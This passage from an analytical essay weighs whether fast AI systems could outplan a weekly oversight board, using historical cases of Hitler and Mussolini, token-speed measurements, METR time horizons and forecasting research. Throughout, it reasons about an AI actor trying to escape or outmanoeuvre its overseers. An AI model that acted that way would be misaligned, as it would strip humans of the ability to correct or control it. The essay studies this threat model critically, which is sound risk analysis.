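
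The other conclusion is that speed was never the main cause, so the cases of Hitler and Mussolini give little support to an argument about fast machines. The conservatives around Hitler failed because they misread him, wanted much of what he wanted and later feared him. An overseer of AI may make the first two mistakes however fast the AI is. Speed could still do harm, though. The German ratios run from below 1 to perhaps 92, on the most generous way of counting, against about a thousand for the ten-minute AI system under a weekly board. No leader of the 1920s or 1930s came near that ratio, so we cannot learn from their careers what happens at it.

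## How fast, how long and in how many copies AI systems think

The cycle ratio of about a thousand is for the invented ten-minute system, but according to premise 2, real AI systems also get many more rounds than Hitler or Mussolini did. People who defend this premise usually talk about "speed", which can refer to three different advantages. An AI system can work faster than a person through a line of thought in which each step builds on the last. It can keep working through nights and weekends, and its owner can run thousands of copies side by side. A system no faster than a person would still gain a good deal from never sleeping, and ten thousand slow copies can produce more than one fast one.

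### The pace of a single line of thought

A language model writes in tokens, each averaging about three-quarters of an English word. It produces them in sequence because each token depends on the earlier ones, so tokens per second is a fair measure of serial speed, the rate at which one line of thought advances. Reasoning models work through a problem at length in tokens before they answer. Those tokens count too, although users often don't see them.

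Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gives speeds for early November 2026 in its *LLM Leaderboard*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrote 89 to 99 tokens a second depending on its settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 77 to 94, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 50 to 67. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which it says produces output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 62.2 tokens a second for the older model, which would put the new one at up to about 80.

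People are much slower. English speakers talk at about 150 words a minute in conversation, or 3.3 tokens a second. In 2019 the psychologist Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies of reading and estimated that people silently read non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a paper by researchers at the California Institute of Technology, estimates that humans think at about 10 bits a second, as Clark reports in *Import AI 384*. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A very fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or roughly ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Competitive Rubik's cube solvers reach 11.8 bits a second, and people memorising a deck of cards against the clock reach 18. The senses take in at least a billion bits a second, but almost none of that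 information is used in making decisions.

Converting bits to tokens depends on how many bits a token carries. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay from inside the robot maker 1X, equates 10 bits a second with one token a second, because picking one token from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits. This treats all 1,024 tokens as equally likely, which they aren't in real English. At one bit per character, an ordinary token carries about four bits, so 10 bits a second is about 2.5 tokens a second, the figure used in the table. The table also includes two much faster services described later.

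| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of reading | Multiple of 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50–67 | 15–20 | 9–13 | 20–27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–94 | 23–28 | 15–18 | 31–38 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89–99 | 27–30 | 17–19 | 36–40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 225 | 142 | 300 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 474 | 299 | 632 |

The strongest models on the November list therefore write 15 to 30 times as fast as people talk. I would not rely on the second digit of any of these multiples.

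Comparing people and models by the words they produce leaves out what people think without words, and much of a model's reasoning only restates what it has already written. When *Ultra Instinct* appeared, people still reacted faster than chat models. The models took half a second or more to begin a reply, so they reacted once or twice a second, while people in conversation adjust to each other five to ten times a second.

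### Why the better settings take longer

A model can write quickly and still be slow to answer. Users can set how much effort a model spends, and GPT-6 Astra began its answer after 2.6 seconds at low effort and 348 seconds at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis measured its writing speed at 50 tokens a second at low effort and 67 at maximum. The model spent the extra time reasoning before it answered. At 67 tokens a second, it could produce about 23,000 tokens in 348 seconds, which would take a person nearly two hours to say aloud.

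Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort needed 627 seconds, so the hypothetical ten-minute system is plausible. It scored 59 on the firm's index of ability, up from 35 at low effort. In a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, from late November, the top model, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, spent an average of 41.5 minutes on each test task. The fastest setting in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna at low effort, took 0.6 minutes but scored 10 on the index, compared with Fable's 65.

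Larger models also run more slowly. Cerebras (2026), a chipmaker, explains that an ordinary AI chip keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, in separate memory. The processor has to fetch the weights from that memory again for every token, so a large model spends much of its time moving data. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because the chips must wait for each other after every layer of the calculation.

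Specialized chips do make models faster, though Cerebras has an interest in saying so, since it sells a processor the size of a dinner plate that holds a model's weights beside the circuits that use them. The same trillion-parameter Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, which VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model nearly 7 times* (2026) puts at 23 times the median provider's speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard rate, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces an Ultrafast mode for all users of that newer model.

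Cheaper fast modes give smaller speedups. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token, without changing the model. Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to AI providers, reports in *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* that the model's fast mode has a median speed of 84 tokens a second, only 25% to 70% above the standard speeds. Celeris-1 is faster than any of these at 1,581 tokens a second, but it has no score on the ability index. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) presented a smaller version of a coding model, which gained speed from its reduced size and wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second.

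Generating tokens faster also doesn't speed up finished work by the same factor. In Cerebras' own tests, Ultrafast mode completed office tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard service and difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. If Ultrafast really did generate tokens 14 times faster, about 12% of the original time on the office tasks and 8% on the exam questions was spent on steps that faster generation cannot shorten, such as running software tools.

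### Sixty-three hours

An office that closes at 18:00 on Friday and opens at 09:00 on Monday is empty for 63 hours. In that time, the ten-minute system completes 378 decision cycles. A model writing 80 tokens a second, the likely speed of Fable 5.2, could write 18 million tokens, or 13.6 million words. A person talking without pause would need 38 forty-hour weeks to say as much. At Anthropic's list price of $40 per million output tokens, this output would cost about $725, plus a charge for the text the model reads.

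At 750 tokens a second, an AI system produces about seven working years of talk in the same weekend. The figure is somewhat under three years if work speeds up only as much as Cerebras' office tasks did.

But a model cannot continue one line of thought that long without interruption. Most leading models can take about a million tokens into account at once, and a model generating 80 tokens a second fills that space in three and a half hours. The software running the model must then condense the earlier work into notes, from which the model continues. This happens about 18 times over a weekend, and anything the notes leave out is lost unless the system saved it elsewhere.

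Not needing rest gives an AI system less of an advantage than people tend to assume. A system that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour office job, but only about twice as long as a politician who works 80 hours in a crisis. Hitler worked outside office hours when it mattered, as with the Reichstag Fire Decree.

People can exploit a weekend too. Hitler announced conscription on a Saturday in March 1935 and sent troops into the Rhineland on a Saturday in March 1936, when British ministers were likely to be in the countryside. But he could not keep making fresh decisions at full strength for all 63 hours of a weekend, then do it again the next. AI systems can come close to doing that. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 worked around the clock for eight days, building a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The result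 started up on a laptop.

### Ten thousand at once

Fable 5.2 built that system by coordinating more than 1,000 subagents, copies that each took a piece of the job. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. CNN reported in October that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool.

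Multiplying the number of agents by the hours they work gives large totals. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The DNA search took 19,950 agent-hours, or about ten working years.

The OpenAI run matches 440 years of human work only in the total number of hours. Ten thousand people who each work for 88 hours also put in 440 working years, but nobody would expect them to achieve what one mathematician might in 440 years, because the mathematician could build each year's work on the last. No chain of reasoning in the OpenAI run could be longer than 88 hours.

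Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers share the rest perfectly, the job speeds up by

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, 10,000 copies finish it just under 10 times faster than one copy would. If only a hundredth does, they finish it 99 times faster, with the equivalent of about 9,900 copies idle, waiting for the sequential steps.

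Even that estimate is too high, because it assumes that copies never repeat one another's work. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits, so many of them will try the same promising idea and overlook the same idea that looks unpromising. They also have to share what they find. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, and if every pair talked, the agents would have time for little else, so somebody has to decide who hears what. Agents that don't hear what they need may break each other's work, as coding agents that share an interface can.

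Some jobs suit copies very well. A DNA database splits easily into portions that agents can search independently. In mathematics, one success among thousands of attempts is enough if a computer can check the proof. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that 10,000 attempts all fail is less than one in 20,000. However, if all the copies share a blind spot, making more attempts doesn't improve the odds.

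Agent-hours also exclude any thinking that people contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who worked with a Copenhagen team on a very similar enzyme finding, suspects that people guided the DNA search more than Anthropic suggested.

Copies matter less for premise 2 than you would expect from their number, because they don't shorten anyone's cycle and mainly give an overseer more to read. Extremist leaders also had many followers. In early 1933 Hitler's stormtroopers outnumbered the Navier–Stokes agents many times over, though they were much worse at sharing what they learned and didn't all have the same skills.

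### Where the very large numbers come from

Measured speeds of 15 to 30 times human speech are far below the figures in the best-known writing on the subject. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "speed superintelligence" as a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His main example is a brain copied in detail into a computer. At 10,000 times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The arithmetic is right, since four years divided by 10,000 is about three and a half hours, but the multiples are illustrations. Bostrom supports the general idea by noting that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through about two billion cycles.

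Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, went much further in his 2008 story "That Alien Message". Humanity is in the AI's position, living in a simulation run by slow-witted beings outside. Three days pass for those beings while people on Earth have half a billion years to study them and plan, a ratio of about 60 billion. Yudkowsky chose a number large enough that a reader would stop thinking of AI as a clever individual in a box, and did not base it on a hardware comparison. The story is at least as much about what a good reasoner can learn from very little evidence.

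The AI researcher Andrew Critch instead shows people slow-motion footage of a railway platform where the crowd hardly moves, and asks them to imagine AI systems acting ten million times faster than people for a year. The figure comes from dividing a chip's billion ticks a second by a neuron's hundred or so firings. Clark finds Critch convincing and thinks speed is the best argument for AI risk. The film shows a much smaller difference in speed. The photographer apparently shot it at 1,300 frames a second for playback at 50, which slows the scene 26 times, very near the measured speed of today's models relative to people.

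Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the same figure of ten million in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one firing neuron, it could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. At that rate, the machine would do a year of human thinking in 53 minutes.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in 2025, forecasts how many chips a leading company will own and divides them between running more copies and running each copy faster. Its fictional company has 200,000 copies of one model in March 2027, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person.

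| Claim | Multiple of human speed | Basis | Compared with an ordinary late-2026 model (about 20) | Compared with Ultrafast mode (about 225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 30–50 | Forecast of chips and how a company divides them | 1.5–2.5 times higher | Lower |
| Bostrom | 10,000 and 1 million | Illustration | 500 and 50,000 times higher | 44 and 4,400 times higher |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 10,000 | Transistors against neurons, divided by 1,000 | 500 times higher | 44 times higher |
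| Critch | 10 million | Transistors against neurons | 500,000 times higher | 44,000 times higher |
| "That Alien Message" | 60 billion | Story device | 3 billion times higher | 270 million times higher |

The comparison between transistors and neurons misjudges how many chip cycles it takes to match one neuron firing. A chip that runs a billion cycles a second and writes 100 tokens a second uses ten million cycles per token. A person speaking takes about 0.3 seconds per token, in which a fast neuron can fire thirty times. The chip therefore uses about 330,000 cycles to do what a brain does in the time of one firing, while Yudkowsky and Soares allowed 1,000. The neuron firing rate is also uncertain. Many neurons fire closer to once a second than a hundred times, and using the lower rate would raise Critch's figure from ten million to a billion for the same chip.

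Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that they were describing what hardware permits, and that today's chips are nowhere near the limit. One change of hardware raised the same model's speed from about 54 tokens a second to 750, and it is reasonable to expect further gains. Companies have so far used much of each improvement to run larger models and let them reason for longer, which raises ability but leaves the wait about as long as before, and they may continue to do so. Nothing measured in 2026 supports planning around a factor of 10,000, but the speeds in *AI 2027* no longer look extravagant, and Aguirre's example of a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the company's pace comes close to describing existing products.

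### Rounds between two weekly meetings

An actor who answers to a weekly meeting has 168 hours between reviews. In that time Hitler completed 1.6 decision cycles at a rate of one major decision every four and a half days, or 7 if he made one decision a day. Working without a break, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort would give about 950 short answers, and GPT-6 Astra at low effort would give about 48,000. Both figures are upper limits on the number of cycles, because an answer alone does not complete one.

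On these numbers, premise 2 is true by a wide margin, but only part of that margin comes from fast thinking. A busy official who made a small decision every ten minutes, forty hours a week, would get 240 rounds, about a quarter of what Opus gets. The whole difference is that Opus keeps working after the official stops for the day or the weekend. Hitler's count is low because it includes only major steps, which depended on elections, signatures and whether other people held their nerve. Counting only an AI system's major steps would shrink its lead, perhaps by a great deal.

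Serial speed increases the amount of thought in each round. In ten minutes Opus can write about 59,000 tokens of reasoning, as much as a person could say aloud in five hours. It can do this for every small choice it makes, all week, while a chancellor preparing for a Wednesday cabinet meeting could give five hours of thought to only one or two questions.

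## What extra thinking time adds to a plan

According to premise 3, extra cycles produce better plans. An actor trying to escape its overseers would benefit most from a plan that still works many steps later, after others have responded to the early steps.

### Depth, running time and reach

Planning depth is the number of dependent steps an actor can plan ahead before its errors make further steps worthless. A step is dependent if it makes sense only once the earlier ones have worked. Suppose a planner gets each step right 99 times in 100, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The chance that a plan of *n* steps works is then

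0.99ⁿ

which falls to 80% at 22 steps and to 50% at 69. If a plan is worthless once it fails more often than it works, this planner's depth is 68 steps. A planner who is right nine times in ten gets only six steps, and one who errs once in a thousand gets about 690.

Extra thinking can increase depth by catching mistakes before the plan starts. If a planner rereads the work and fixes nine of every ten errors, the error rate falls to a tenth and depth rises about tenfold. But rereading only helps with mistakes the planner can recognise. Hugenberg could have reread his plan for a farming recovery every evening and it would still have looked sound to him, because he had misjudged who would get the credit for the recovery.

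A system can run for a long time and still produce a plan with only one step. If someone asks an AI system to get a bill through a hostile committee and lets it run for a week, it might draft a letter to the chair, then criticise and rewrite it 5,000 times, with each version building on the last. The final letter may be superb, but the whole plan is to send it, and if the chair refuses, the system has to start again. This case is hard to judge because the drafts really did depend on one another, so somebody reading the log would see a week of continuous thought and could easily mistake it for a week's worth of strategy.

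A plan's depth also doesn't depend on how far into the future it reaches. "Buy land at the edge of the city and sell it in 2046" covers twenty years in two steps, while a chess combination can have a dozen dependent moves and take only a minute to play. Hitler's plan of November 1932 was about three steps deep: become chancellor, win a majority for an enabling act, and govern under it.

### How METR measures the length of a task

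The best-known measurements related to planning depth come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent they then fitted a curve relating success to human time. The curve can be written as

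chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the hours in a 16-hour horizon are human working time, used to measure how difficult a task is. They don't mean that the system can work alone for 16 hours, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go. The people METR times are skilled but new to the project, like a freelance contractor on the first day, so someone who knew the code well would probably need less time.

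METR also doesn't count a collection of short tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand copies of an AI system could each solve one. METR's typical long task is fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. This makes the time horizon fairly close to planning depth, but the match is loose because a person may need two days for a task simply because there is a lot to read.

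Longer tasks aren't always harder for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes as tasks lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

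### Sixteen hours, or four, or ten minutes

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is so wide because few of the tasks were too hard for the model, and METR warns that it cannot measure reliably above 16 hours with this set of tasks. According to METR, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. Only five of those times are based on timing a person doing the work, and the other 26 are estimates.

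According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the same model's horizon at 80% success was about four hours. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the graph does not address reliable performance at all. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%, *k* in the formula is 1, so the odds of success double each time the task length halves. The model would then succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks and reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

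Which of these horizons matters depends on the consequences of failure. A system searching for a proof can fail half the time and try again, but one acting against its overseers may get only one attempt, because a failure could reveal what it was doing. If so, the ten-minute figure is a better guide than the sixteen-hour one.

METR's newest results, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, include tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

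The newer models are hard to measure because METR would have to pay many experts for weeks of work to time such tasks properly, and most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The choice of method also matters more near the top of the range. METR (2026) found in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. The trend is much better established than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several other ways of handling the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

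METR also set tasks that require judgement, where no program can check the answer. It asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There were only a few such tasks, so they are weak evidence of how fast judgement is improving.

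### The same models on a company's own work

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the tasks company staff give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on research tasks that take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. In its September post, OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates are consistent with that announcement, because a system that fails at most day-long tasks can still finish some longer ones.

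Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring takes the longest of the three, sometimes days, but it mostly means repeating the same short judgement, which may be why agents did best at it.

Naam used these data to estimate that success drops below 80% when tasks are longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam raised OpenAI's success rates because some of the recorded failures probably happened when a researcher asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or when a software tool broke. Without this adjustment, the OpenAI estimate would be shorter than 16 minutes.

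OpenAI's two published October figures allow a rough check. If we take the middle of each range as the typical task length, a METR-style curve through both points crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, with no adjustment. The same calculation gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes for the March figures. By this estimate, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a quarter. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but the pattern is consistent with Naam's finding that reliability on ordinary work has improved much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts.

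Naam puts the benchmark estimates at 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of roughly nine and six hours on METR's scale. But the benchmark and real figures are based on how long different people take to do a task. Naam notes that a specialist might do a METR task up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, and the staff of an AI company are specialists. Dividing by ten leaves a factor of three or four. Staff may also hand over harder jobs as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a factor of three is a large difference for a plan that has to work the first time.

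Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded models by hand on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which require gathering context and using tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October round, in which the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round with newer models, in which Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

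How the models fell short matters more to premise 3 than their scores do. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that stops at its first attempt gains nothing from the other 999 rounds, and one that tries again can still keep the worse version if it can't tell which is better.

### What ten doublings are worth

Board games give the cleanest measurements of how much thinking time helps, because a tester can run the same program with more or less time and count the wins. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against each other that differed only in how far they looked ahead. Looking one move further, counting each side's moves separately, added about 200 rating points at shallow depths and less at greater depths. Chess programmers have long used a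 rule of thumb that doubling a program's time adds 50 to 70 points.

A thousandfold increase in thinking time is almost exactly ten doublings. If each doubling adds 60 rating points, the total gain is 600, and under the standard rating formula a player rated 600 points higher is expected to score 97% of the available game points. If the first doubling adds 60 rating points and each later one adds 10% less than the one before, ten doublings add 391, and the stronger player's expected score is 90%. The next thousandfold increase, from a thousand to a million, would add only 136 more rating points.

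Even these calculations overstate the benefit of extra thinking time at the highest level of chess. In leading correspondence tournaments, players may take days over a move and consult any program, and nearly all the games end in draws. Chess is probably a draw with best play, so once both sides avoid serious mistakes, more thinking can't produce a win.

Gains shrink because looking ahead gets expensive. If every step leaves *b* options worth examining, each further step multiplies the work by *b*, and a thousand times as much thinking adds

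log 1,000 ÷ log *b*

steps. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. A program that examined all of them would see two moves further with a thousand times the time. One that ignored the hopeless ones and examined six would see four further.

Language models show similar returns. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported results on a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. With one attempt per problem the model got 74% right. With 1,000 attempts, and a second program to pick the most promising answer, it got 93%. Its errors fell by a factor of less than four. (The 1,000 attempts were separate, so this tests the breadth of thinking and not one long line of it.)

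| Setting | Starting point | With about 1,000 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 60 points for every doubling | 50% of the points | 97% of the points |
| Chess, each doubling worth 10% less than the last | 50% of the points | 90% of the points |
| o1 on competition mathematics | 74% correct | 93% correct |
| Planning with 6 options worth examining per step | Current depth | 4 more steps |
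| Planning with 10 options worth examining per step | Current depth | 3 more steps |

The first stretch of reasoning adds far more than the last. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests the model when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning, and estimates that its 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. With reasoning and tools, the horizon is a 40-hour work week, which is 60 to 160 times longer, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index of ability at maximum effort, but Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that one setting lower it scores 62 and only ties with its rivals. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) even built tasks on which models became less accurate the longer they reasoned, such as simple counting questions padded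 with irrelevant details.

METR found something similar when it compared what people and AI agents achieve with the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which took its task from a volunteer competition to shorten the training of a small language model. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people needed about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 should buy about 4%. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 a run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and two others made no real progress. In METR's tests, agents generally do well on small budgets and fall behind people as budgets grow. The six models are now some months old, and newer ones may use the money better.

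A better model often helps more than extra time does. OpenAI reports that in simulated runs of a computer-use test, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

### When other people react

None of METR's original tasks involves another agent. Kwa and colleagues, whom Witkin quotes on this limitation in *Against the METR graph*, expected that having to coordinate or compete with others would make tasks harder. Very few of the tasks punish mistakes, either. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals in real workplaces often shift during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. A struggle for control of a government or a company has all of these features, so horizons measured on software tasks don't directly apply to it.

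Extra thinking time can improve a plan even when opponents are working against it. In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of poker, a game in which players hide their cards and bluff. Noam Brown, one of its two creators, has said that letting such a program think for about 20 seconds a hand improved it as much as scaling it up 100,000 times. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and break them, is closer to politics. In 2022 a team at Meta tested a program called Cicero in 40 online games against people. It negotiated in ordinary English and chose its moves based on what it predicted the other players would do. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

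These are the best cases for applying premise 3 to politics, and they deserve some weight. But they are games with a fixed board, a short list of legal moves and an agreed way to win, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn which positions are good. A chancellor's adviser can't get that kind of practice. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That game hides information and punishes bad long-term choices, but its enemies follow set rules and don't study the player.

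War games with language models have so far tested how the models tend to act more than how well they plan. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models of the time run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The experiment didn't vary how long the models thought, so it doesn't show whether more thought would have produced better strategy.

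Forecasting research gives a better idea of how far ahead anyone can predict political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades, and their accuracy declined towards chance for events around five years away. In a later tournament that Tetlock helped run, however, the best forecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary participants were at 100. Their advantage came mostly from judgement and careful updating.

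AI has now caught up with people at forecasting. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

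The speed with which that gap closed gives some support to premise 3, but the tie counts somewhat against it. The bots can give each question far more thought than the professionals can, but so far they have only matched them. Perhaps both are close to the limit of what anyone could know in advance, or perhaps the bots still use their time poorly.

The more accurately a planner guesses how others will respond, the more such guesses a plan can rely on. Suppose a planner guesses each response of a minister or general correctly 70% of the time. A plan that relies on two such guesses works 49% of the time. At 80% accuracy, a plan can rely on three guesses and still work more than half the time, and at 90% it can rely on six.

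A planner with extra time can prepare an answer to every likely response instead of relying on one guess. An AI system is well suited to this because it could draft a hundred statements before a board meeting, while a politician's staff might manage three. But the number of drafts grows quickly as the plan looks further ahead. With ten likely responses at each stage, the planner needs ten drafts for the first stage, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third, and the actual response may still be one it didn't anticipate.

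Powerful actors can also see further ahead by limiting what others can do. Hitler's government didn't have to forecast how the Communist deputies would vote on the Enabling Act, because it had made sure none of them could attend. Forecasters usually have no influence over the events they predict, so their record understates how far ahead a person with police powers can plan. An AI agent without such powers has to rely on prediction.

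### The value of a round

An extra decision cycle gives an actor more time to think and a chance to see what its last action did. The second benefit can be much larger. A planner that can think only six steps ahead can complete a 600-step project if it sees the result of each step and corrects its mistakes as it goes. Agents that write software work this way, because they can run a test and see within seconds or minutes whether a change worked. The same is true of mathematics with a proof checker, and of much of computer hacking, where an attacker can see whether a password opens the account. Premise 3 is well supported in these fields, and a system with a thousand rounds between meetings can get much further than one with seven.

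In politics, a planner often can't see the result of a step until other people have responded, so most of the extra rounds add only more thought about the same facts. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker in politics. More thought still helps, but the benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An opponent with a thousand times as many rounds can probably see a few more steps ahead and prepare better answers to the likely objections.

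The events of 1933 also suggest that a plan may not need to look many steps ahead. Hitler did not foresee the Reichstag fire when he made his three-step plan, but the plan succeeded anyway because the people who could have blocked it didn't want to. A system with overseers like these could succeed by planning no further than he did, and its extra thinking time would make little difference. A few more steps of foresight might determine whether it succeeded if its overseers read proposals closely and were willing to refuse them.

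Any estimate of how deeply these systems can plan will also go out of date quickly. If the length of the software tasks they can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year. A board that tested its system in January and still relied on the result the following January would be planning for a system that could finish tasks only a tenth as long as current systems can.

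## Where a plan must wait for other people

How long Hitler took to get the Enabling Act after his appointment as chancellor depended more on the political calendar than on how fast anyone thought. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February 1933, Germans voted on 5 March, and the new deputies first met on 21 March. Those gaps of 32 and 16 days account for 48 of the 52 days between Hitler's appointment and the Reichstag's vote for the act on 23 March. Thinking instantly would have saved him at most four days, unless he had also brought the dates forward.

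Gaps like these are external waits, and according to premise 4 a fast AI system's plans need not contain many of them.

### Sorting the steps of a plan

Any political plan mixes steps that a planner can finish alone with steps that need someone else to answer, vote, travel, trust or obey.

| Step | What the planner waits for | Does faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
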